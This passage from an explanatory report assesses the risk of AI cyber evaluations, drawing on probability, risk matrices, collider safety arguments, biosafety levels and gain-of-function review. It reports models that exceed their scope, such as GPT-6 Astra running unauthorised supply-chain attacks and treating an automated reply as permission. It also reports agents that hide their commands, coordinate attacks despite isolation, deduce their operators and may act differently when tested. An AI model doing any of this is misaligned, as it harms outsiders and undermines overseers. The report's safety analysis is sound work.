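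| Assumption | Chance of at least one affected run | Average number of affected runs | Affected runs if anything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own 5% chance of an open route | 99.97% | 8.2 | About 8 |
| All runs share one 5% chance | 5% | 8.2 | About 164 |

Both rows have the same average, but that average would mislead anyone planning for the consequences. With a shared fault, 19 out of 20 tests have no affected runs and the twentieth has about 164. Treating the runs as independent greatly overstates how often a test goes wrong and understates how severe the problem is when it does.

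The exponent in the formula should be the number of things that can fail separately. If the contractor configured the network separately for each of the 40 challenges, with a 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Each fault would expose only 50 runs, but at AISI's rate, an event is about 99% likely in 50 runs.

Anthropic's figure has the same weakness, since four of its six affected runs were attempts at the same challenge. According to a commentary in SC Media, the contractor, Irregular, traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario, and OpenAI was another of those customers. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three different fictional scenarios. Either way, the six runs seem to reflect one underlying mistake, and a single example isn't enough to estimate how often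 such mistakes happen.

SC Media proposes keeping a dated record of each run's environment version, network policy, model and safeguards, so that a customer can later check whether a faulty set-up affected its test. Such records would also make the calculation more accurate, because Anthropic and its contractor could divide by the number of runs that had a live connection instead of by 141,006.

AISI's runs were not independent either, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. The true interval around its 8% figure is therefore wider than 4.5% to 14%.

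### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a team has had no events in n independent earlier runs, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n on p, the probability of an event per run. This limit is the value of p at which the chance of n clean runs is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For the five AISI models without an affected run, 3/44 gives an upper limit of about 7% per run, not far below the 8% for all seven models together. A pilot of 300 clean runs would lower the limit to 1%, but at that rate an event would still be nearly certain over 2,000 runs. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an event over the whole test is below 5%, the team would need about 117,000 clean runs. Even a full test of 2,000 clean runs gives little reassurance about the next 2,000, because the chance of an event in them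 could still be as high as 95%. That figure is the pessimistic end of what the record allows, not a forecast.

The rule also requires the next run to be like the previous ones, so a clean record with one model doesn't carry over to a more capable one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take control of it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two newer OpenAI models succeeded, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs.

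An evaluator who had watched Sol fail 100 times would have put the upper limit on the chance of success at 3%, which would have been too low for the next model. A router error gave the newer models a better starting position than AISI intended, which may have contributed to their success. The network also had automated protection but no human defenders. Even so, the result is a warning against trusting a sandbox because older models never got out.

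A time limit can make a model's record look safer than it is. GPT-6 Astra's median run on this network took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. Each run in the invented test lasts at most a day, so most of GPT-6 Astra's attempts would have run out of time. The team might have credited the barrier with stopping the model, and a faster successor might then have got past it.

These models attacked the network because AISI told them to. To rate row 1, the team also needs to know how often a model attacks something without permission.

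### What measured tendencies can tell a team

AISI measured this in a simulation before the release of GPT-6 Astra, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed supply-chain attacks on simulated targets outside the test's scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment.

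The test software may account for part of Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The rate might have been lower if the reply had been "no".

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

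Both sets of results can be correct, because a model's tendencies depend on the situation. Astra may respect a boundary in most work and still cross it when a hard task seems to require attacking someone else's software. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A team planning a cyber test with the safeguards off should give AISI's figures more weight, because AISI's set-up is closer to its own. A team that can't tell which set-up is closer should use the higher rate.

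The drop of more than 100-fold that OpenAI found with its production set-up suggests how much such differences matter. But the finding is preliminary, and OpenAI's report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. The report also expresses the drop as a ratio, which a team can't use without a starting rate.

If AISI's 8.2% is the starting rate, a 100-fold drop makes it 0.082%. With an open connection, the expected number of affected runs out of 2,000 falls from 164 to fewer than two, but the chance of at least one is still about 81%. With the 5% chance of a shared fault, the overall likelihood of at least one event falls only from 5% to 4%. The benefit is therefore almost entirely a reduction in the amount of harm.

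All these simulations leave things out. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since a model that detects it is in a simulation may behave better if it infers that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. A simulation also can't reproduce everyone an agent might meet outside it. In July a real maintainer refused the malicious code, but a less careful one might have accepted it. And a simulated attack doesn't show how many people would have installed the package.

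AISI used earlier incidents to find these failures, and it says that spotting new kinds remains an open technical problem. A 0% rate for known kinds of misbehaviour therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the overall rate.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

The 5% chance of a network fault was invented, and a real team would need a basis for its figure. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI models because nobody can divide a model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways that no diagram includes. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and breaking a complicated scenario into pieces that people can judge one at a time.

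Splitting row 1 this way separates a question about the network from a question about the model. A network engineer has seen many badly configured networks and can make an informed guess about this one. Hardly anyone has comparable experience with a model that finished training last month, so measuring its tendency, even in a simulation, is usually better than relying on opinion.

Suppose three engineers, working separately, put the chance of an open route at 1%, 5% and 20%. The average is about 9%, but the team would learn more by asking why the estimates differ. The engineer who said 20% may know that the company renting out the servers leaves connections open by default, which the team can check in an afternoon. If the engineers had discussed their estimates first, they might have agreed on 5% without anyone mentioning the default setting.

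Some engineers are also better at these estimates than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on expert judgement, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. A small team can do something similar by asking its engineers to predict the results of the next ten network checks and scoring their predictions. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, but the team may be able to identify someone who is always certain and often wrong.

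### Severity for people outside the test

The Air Force's severity bands are poorly suited to rating a stolen password or a deleted account. The bands below illustrate what a team could use instead.

| Severity | Harm to people and organisations outside the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | An agent contacts or scans outsiders but gains no access, and they lose a few minutes at most. | A scan that a firewall blocks |
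| Marginal | An agent deceives someone or changes an outside system, and the team can put it right within a day. | GPT-4's false excuse to the TaskRabbit worker |
| Critical | An agent takes private data, destroys data or runs malicious code on outsiders' machines, and the team can trace everyone affected. | Opus 4.7's access to a company's production data |
| Catastrophic | Someone suffers a serious injury or dies, an essential service fails, or the harm spreads further than the team can trace. | None of the 2026 test incidents described earlier |

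Whether an incident is rated Critical or Catastrophic depends partly on whether the team can find the people affected and warn them. Anthropic could work out who probably owned the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. If the package had stayed up for a month under a popular name, nobody could have warned everyone who installed it.

Past outcomes are a poor guide to severity, so the rating should cover what could credibly have happened. AISI's most serious case caused no known harm, and a team that rated it by outcome would probably call it Negligible. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the project could have run it. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, and dependent on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The team should not count an outsider's caution as one of its own controls.

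A single hazard can also lead to harms of different severity, each with its own likelihood. In row 1, the most likely serious harm is Critical. Suppose each affected run has a 1 in 500 chance of causing Catastrophic harm instead. With 164 affected runs, the chance of at least one Catastrophic outcome is 1 − 0.998¹⁶⁴, or about 28%. The fault itself has a 5% chance of occurring, so the chance of a Catastrophic outcome for the whole test is 5% × 28%, or about 1.4%.

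The table below applies the Air Force's probability levels and ratings to these invented figures. It assumes that every exposed test causes at least Critical harm, which is deliberately pessimistic.

| Controls | Chance of at least Critical harm | Chance of Catastrophic harm | Rating for row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, Level B: High | 1.4%, Level B: High | High |
| A network check that catches nine faults in ten | 0.5%, Level C: Medium | 0.14%, Level C: High | High |
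| The same check, plus monitoring that stops the test after three affected runs | 0.5%, Level C: Medium | 0.003%, Level D: Medium | Medium |

If the team had rated only the most likely harm, the network check would have seemed enough to bring row 1 down to Medium. Monitoring doesn't make the fault rarer, but it brings the Catastrophic outcome down by limiting how many runs can cause harm before someone intervenes. All of this assumes that the team can quantify the worst outcome, which it can't always do.

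### Cox's objections to the matrix

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that grids of this kind can mislead their users. One of his objections is that a typical matrix gives very different risks the same rating, so it can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The Air Force's grid has this problem because it rates a Catastrophic hazard High whether the chance is 0.2% or 90%. In the invented test, the production set-up would cut the expected number of affected runs 100-fold, but the likelihood would stay in Level B. A team that looked only at the rating could conclude that the change had achieved nothing.

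Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The Air Force's grid rates a 1.2% chance of losing $700,000 as High, because its severity is Critical and its likelihood is Level B. It rates a 50% chance of losing $500,000 as only Medium, because its severity is Marginal, even though its likelihood is Level A. The average loss is $8,400 in the first case and $250,000 in the second, about 30 times as much.

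According to Cox, the errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and the matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Hazards in AI tests seem likely to follow that pattern, since agents probe their surroundings far more often than they break into companies. A frequent, mild hazard and a rare, severe one can be close in average harm, and their ratings then depend on which side of a boundary each estimate falls.

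The usual defence of a risk matrix is that it is meant to organise discussion, not measure risk. Row 1 gives this some support, because the team noticed the Catastrophic outcome when the grid had a column for it, and a single figure for average harm could have hidden it.

The defence is weaker when a team uses the ratings to decide which hazard to work on first. In the Air Force example, the team would spend its money on the $8,400 problem. The team can avoid this by writing the estimated probability, the expected number of people affected and the source of each figure next to the rating. Reviewers need the source because "Level B" looks the same in the register whether the number came from 122 real runs or from one engineer's guess.

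## Rating hazards whose worst case is unknown

The 1.4% chance of Catastrophic harm in row 1 depends on an invented rate of 1 such outcome per 500 affected runs. To replace that rate, the team would have to know how much harm is possible, how likely it is and what could cause it. People tend to call a gap in any of these "unknown risk", but each gap needs a different remedy.

An unbounded hazard has no credible upper limit on its harm. In the invented cyber test, an agent might release a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The team may have some idea of how often agents publish code, but it can't predict how far the program would spread.

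Even when the worst case is obvious, a team may not know how likely it is. For example, an agent might wipe the contractor's own test servers, which would cost $200,000 to rebuild but hurt nobody outside the company. Because the model is new, the team has no past runs that show how often it would do this.

A hazard is poorly characterised if people understand its causes or likelihood too little to rate it with confidence. Sometimes nobody has thought of the cause, as was probably the case with the joint attack by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents.

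| What is missing | Example | What the Air Force's grid does with it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the harm | An agent releases a program that copies itself. | It goes in the Catastrophic column, beside the loss of one aircraft. Below one in a million, the rating is Low. |
| A likelihood | An agent wipes $200,000 worth of test servers. | The rating is Medium if the team guesses 2%, Low at 0.5% and Negligible at 0.05%. |
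| A cause | Isolated agents organise a joint attack. | The hazard has no row and therefore no rating. |

Without a known limit on the harm, the team also can't calculate the average harm, because the average depends on the largest outbreak it counts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program infects about 10 machines, and each tenfold larger outbreak is five times less likely. If the team counts outbreaks of up to 1,000 machines, the average is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 machines per test. If it counts outbreaks of up to a billion machines, the average is about 51. Half of that comes from the billion-machine outbreak, which has a chance of about 1 in 39 million and would be rated Low.

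More runs would improve the estimate for the servers, but they wouldn't show where an outbreak would stop. A method such as STPA may find a cause that was missed without estimating how much harm it could do. Other fields have dealt with these gaps in four main ways: proving a limit, restricting what a test can reach, matching containment to the class of agent, and reviewing the work before it starts.

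### Proving a limit: the atmosphere and the colliders

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air around it enough to make nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the bomb project.

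The burning could spread only if the fusing nuclei released more energy than the hot air lost as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations and found that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. Even at the worst temperature, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could produce that temperature. A further loss of energy to light would widen the margin.

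An argument like this removes a hazard from the register instead of giving it a likelihood, but it is only as good as the physics it uses. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. A similar error of a factor of two or more in the atmosphere calculation would have exceeded the margin of 1.6, although the bombs of 1945 were still far too small to reach the dangerous temperature.

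Physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might destroy the Earth. A collision might make a black hole that swallows the planet. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that spreads outwards at the speed of light. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

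In this case, similar collisions had already occurred in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than an LHC collision. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to roughly 100,000 complete LHC programmes, without destroying it.

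Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the same reasoning to estimate the risk that a collision would destabilize empty space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei, and about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe from which their effects could have reached us. They therefore put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

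One objection to the cosmic-ray argument is that a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it makes flies on at high speed and may leave the Earth before doing harm, while two colliding beams can leave their products almost standing still. Ellis and colleagues reply that the Earth or the Sun would have stopped any electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays. Very dense stars would have stopped even uncharged ones, and those stars still exist.

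Strangelets were harder to exclude this way. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without converting it. This is no evidence about RHIC, however, if strangelets form only when gold hits gold, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues were sceptical of all these assumptions, though the review conceded that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require four conditions, each of which experts considered unlikely: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, collisions produce such lumps, and the lumps have a negative charge.

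### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord and colleagues think it is naive to take such figures at face value. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the safety argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The bar means "given that". Suppose the report claims a risk of 10⁻⁹, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 10⁻³, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also 10⁻³. Then:

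P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Claiming a smaller figure would barely lower it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke at an Oxford conference of black-hole probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a claimed figure that small, the risk would still be about 10⁻⁶ if the chances of a flaw and of catastrophe given a flaw stayed the same.

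A 10⁻³ chance of a flaw is probably optimistic for many arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The chance of an error can also grow with the length of an argument. One analysis of strangelets at RHIC, which put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, needed about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

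When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Nobody would be alive to record a destroyed Earth, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found a limit on the risk that was even lower than before, 10⁻¹² a year. The argument's conclusion still held despite the flaw, which shows why the chance of catastrophe given a flaw can be far below 1.

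Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. They make the very pessimistic assumption that there is a 90% chance their method is wrong and the report's figure of 10⁻⁹ is right. The combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This answer works for pencils but gives no threshold for how plausible a mechanism has to be before it counts. For the LHC, they concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, because nobody had justified a low enough value for P(X|not A). The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides would have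 expected it.

Someone judging a test plan can use the formula less to calculate a risk than to ask what else would prevent the catastrophe if the safety argument failed. The LHC reviewers, for example, expected any black hole to evaporate, and had further arguments about electric charge and dense stars in case it didn't.

### What could take the place of cosmic rays?

The closest AI equivalent to the cosmic-ray record is past use of AI models. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found no Catastrophic incident. The rule of three would put the chance of such an incident below about 1 in 160 million per transcript, or about 1 in 80,000 for a test of 2,000 runs.

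These figures aren't a safety limit for a new model. The cosmic-ray argument works because cosmic rays had already exceeded the collider's energy, whereas a new model is usually more capable than those in the record. Many transcripts also came from runs that had no route to the outside. Physicists faced a similar mismatch, since cosmic-ray products move fast and collider products move slowly, but they could look for denser stars. An AI team has no such option, because a new model has no past runs to examine.

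Human hackers may be a better comparison in one respect. Skilled people have attacked computer networks for decades, and most networks still work or recover. That record gives some reassurance about a model that attacks no better, faster or in greater numbers than people do, but much less about hundreds of agents that share every discovery at once, as OpenAI's did.

The problem is worse for AI because nobody has a theory that predicts the most harm a given model could do. Jaffe and colleagues could argue that the laws of physics won't suddenly change at slightly higher energies, but Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly.

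### Limiting what the test can reach

An AI team can still use physics to set a worst case if it designs the test so that the machines limit what the model can do. Nobody can prove what a new model is unable to do, but an engineer can show that a computer with no cable and no radio can't send a package to a public software repository.

The Wright brothers worked in a similar way. Otto Lilienthal had died in a glider crash, and the brothers had no theory of how to control an aircraft. They sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites. When they climbed aboard, they flew fairly low over soft sand. They couldn't say how often a glider would crash, but they had made the crashes less harmful.

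*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes risk as an interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A company that builds a chemical plant far from any town reduces exposure, because a leak would reach fewer people. The distance protects the town whatever causes the leak, even if nobody has identified that cause.

In the invented test, the agents are permitted only one outside connection, to the model on the developer's servers. The team could move the model onto machines in the same room and disconnect the room. The worst an agent could then do directly is wreck $200,000 worth of servers, and the team can rate that harm. But a copy of the model's weights would be in the contractor's building, where somebody could steal it, and people would still carry transcripts out of the room.

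"Nothing can get out" is itself a safety argument, so the formula applies to it. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of Catastrophic harm if the network is exactly as they have drawn it. The earlier example had a 5% chance that the network was wrong, and a 28% chance of Catastrophic harm if it was:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4%

This is the same figure as in row 1. The engineers' estimate of one in a million makes no visible difference to it, and a new estimate of one in a billion wouldn't either. The team can lower the figure only by making the drawing more reliable or by reducing the harm if the drawing is wrong.

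Unlike anything in a collider, an AI agent may search for the mistakes in its safety case, such as a route out of the sandbox that an engineer forgot. P(X|not A) will therefore often be much higher for a sandbox than for a collider.

### Assigning containment by class

Biologists often have to work with an organism before anyone can estimate the chance of an accident in their laboratory, and they use a scheme that doesn't require that estimate. Experts sort organisms into four risk groups by how serious a disease each one causes and whether treatment exists. The risk group is the starting point for choosing one of four biosafety levels, each with its own rules for equipment, buildings and training. Level 1 is for organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus.

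The level also affects which incidents laboratories must report. In August 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed new biosafety rules for the laboratories it supports, with responses due by 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). According to NIH's summary, the draft would require laboratories at levels 3 and 4 to report every incident, including potential exposures, even if nobody falls ill. Laboratories at level 2 would have to report a narrower set of events.

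Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels. Classes are useful to a test team because each one comes with a full set of controls, so nobody has to argue over whether an escape is Remote or Occasional. A team could also copy the reporting rule and, in the highest class, count a single attempted connection to an outside address as an incident, even if the firewall blocked it.

The class is hard to assign because it depends on what the model can do, which is what the test is meant to find out. A laboratory with an unidentified sample can handle it at a higher containment level until it knows more. An AI team could likewise begin with the strictest containment, run short tests of the most relevant skills, and relax the controls only if the results justify it. It should not simply copy the previous model's class. For example, a class based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's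 hardened network would have been too low for GPT-6 Astra.

Other differences are harder to work around. Unlike a virus, a model may be able to do much more when it has better tools or other agents to work with. The class therefore has to cover the whole set-up, and the team has to assign it again whenever the set-up changes. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, which a virus doesn't do, so a low score is weaker grounds for relaxing containment than a high score is for tightening it.

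### Requiring review before the work begins

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. It can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but a laboratory accident could conceivably start one. The United States has tried several forms of special review for this research since 2012. In 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments until the government had a new policy.

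In July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that replaces the earlier ones. It lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. They may fund research that could lead to one of them, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

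The scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution first write a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan that changes the experiment to avoid the prohibited outcomes. The independent body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. If approved work later seems like it may meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Penalties include up to five years without federal funding for life sciences.

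Much of this system was still unfinished in early October 2026. The policy gives agencies until 18 October to set up the review body, but it contains two deadlines for issuing guidance, one in mid-November and the other in mid-January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the expected date for the policy to take effect. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the review procedures exist. Most of the policy's requirements depend on federal funding, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organisations.

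The new policy relies on outcomes, whereas earlier rules relied more on lists of organisms. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this because no list can cover everything biologists might do. Others think the wording is too vague. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. It adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is right, the suspension has halted much work that is unlikely to start a pandemic.

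AI developers would also have to define by outcome which tests need review, because a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. A rule might cover any test that trains a model to be better at causing harm, or any test that lets a reduced-safeguard model contact strangers. AISI's open-internet test would have qualified, and a reviewer could have asked whether it needed the open connection. The register for a test that is already going ahead can easily omit that question.

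The policy also has a gap that AI developers should not copy. Its definition of "has the potential" excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This spares much harmless research from review. But Ord and colleagues warn about such cases, because a confident judgement that an outcome is very unlikely may itself be wrong. A review rule for unbounded hazards should depend first on whether anyone can name a limit to the harm, and then on how likely the harm seems.

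The 24-hour rule would help less than it appears to, because the 24 hours start only when somebody notices a problem, and Anthropic took months to find its incidents. The biology policy doesn't settle how to test AI models on biology, because it doesn't cover purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A model could design a dangerous organism on a computer without violating the policy, though a plan to build the organism would fall under it.

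### Is a register enough?

The table compares the register with the four alternatives.

| Approach | What it can provide | What it requires | Main weakness in an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and risk matrix | Controls, checks and owners for known hazards | Known causes, a rough likelihood and a limit on the harm | A new model may change all of these. |
| Proof of a limit | A worst case based on theory | Laws that hold beyond past cases | Nobody has such laws for model behaviour. |
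| Limited reach | A worst case set by design | Knowledge of every route out | Agents may find a route that the team missed. |
| Containment class | Controls that don't depend on the odds of an accident | Knowledge of what the model can do | The test is meant to find this out. |
| Review before the work | A decision on whether to run the test at all | A rule for which tests need review | Models may change faster than reviewers can work. |

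The best argument for relying on registers is that the failures of 2026 were ordinary. A simple check would have found Anthropic's open connection, AISI needed to reconsider an old judgement, and OpenAI already knew that agents had compromised its shared service. The recorded harms were also limited. For example, 15 systems ran Mythos 5's package.

Special methods also take time. A 90-day review would take more than four times as long as the 20-day test it covers. If the developer released the model anyway, the delay would leave the developer with less information about the risks. Rough probabilities do not justify abandoning ratings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested figures, since doing nothing is also a choice.

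One argument against relying on registers is that outsiders' caution largely limited the harm in past tests. No test plan included that caution as a control, so the next test could cause more harm.

A register also treats hazards as things that fail, whereas an agent can work against the controls. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Whether models have intent in the human sense doesn't matter much here. METR found agents that disguised the commands they had run. A control that fails 5% of the time against random faults may fail far more often against a program that keeps looking for the cases it misses. If the model is also more capable than the last one, the old failure rate may be no guide at all.

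Finally, a matrix can rate a permanent catastrophe Low if the team thinks it improbable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that humanity can't tolerate such an event even once, because nobody could recover from it and learn. A rating system built around repeated, recoverable accidents is therefore the wrong tool for any test that could cause one. Their argument concerns much stronger AI systems than those in the 2026 incidents, and it isn't evidence that an ordinary cyber test carries such a risk.

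The team should still start with the register, since most known failures would have fitted in it. But before rating a hazard, the team should write down what would stop the harm from growing. "The model isn't good enough" and "somebody outside would notice" are not acceptable answers, the first because the test is supposed to find out how good the model is. If the team has no better answer, it should write "no known limit" instead of a rating, and then reduce what the test can reach or send the plan for special review.

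Row 1 fails this check for the self-copying program. The row's rating was lowered to Medium partly because monitoring would stop the test after three affected runs, but stopping the runs would not stop copies of a program that had already left the sandbox.

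## Lowering the risk without spoiling the measurement

Row 1 needs stronger controls, and the team can look for them in the Air Force's order of preference. For an AI test, the team would first consider dropping the test, then replacing it with a safer one, isolating it or monitoring it, and would rely on instructions to the model only as a last resort. Unlike dropping the test, instructions work only if the model follows them. Each choice also changes what the test measures, so the team has to weigh the information it would lose.

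### Dropping a test, or part of one

A test is not worth its risk if no result would change a decision. For example, a developer that has already decided to give a new model its strongest safeguards doesn't need a test used only to choose between safeguards. Mckernon and Shovelain, in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, advise against running every test on every model. They prefer tests that catch problems early enough to make later tests unnecessary.

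More often, the team can drop part of a test. The developer in the invented example requires stronger safeguards at a score of 45%, or 18 of the 40 challenges. Once the model has solved 18, the remaining runs can't change that decision. The team can also stop attempting a challenge once the model has solved it. If the model solves 16 challenges, each within ten attempts, this removes at least 640 of the 2,000 runs, but the developer then can't distinguish a model that always solves a challenge from one that got lucky once. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that similarly continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable.

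Cutting attempts at unsolved challenges weakens the measurement more. If a model solves a challenge in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of including a success, but ten have only an 18% chance. A shared network fault is also just as likely in a test of 500 runs as in one of 2,000, so cutting runs only reduces the number that the fault exposes.

### Replacing the target

Dangerous-capability evaluations already rely on proxy tasks, and *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation needs evaluators to state their assumptions. The most important assumption is usually that performance on the proxy predicts performance on the real task. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that a model can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Using a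 safer proxy therefore weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a success.

In cyber tests, the usual substitute is a simulated network. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own networks because the challenges were unrealistic, fairly simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. These networks include several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

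The hardened network that GPT-6 Astra took over, which belonged to a fictional company, shows how much a good simulation can reveal. The agents received only a goal. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier networks.

The simulation was inaccurate in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Nobody was responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well with the software running the simulation. Both probably made the models look more dangerous. But the network also had no real users, cloud identity services or forgotten old systems. Real attackers often exploit these, so a real company might be easier to break into. AISI also expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide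 could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

A model may also recognise a simulation. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Removing the clues that make this possible makes a test safer, because an agent that escapes will know less about its operators. It also makes the test more realistic, because the agent has less reason to behave differently than it would outside a test.

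Chemists need different substitutes. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and a centre at NIST have developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, such as a process that would work for either a useful material or a dangerous one. Models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

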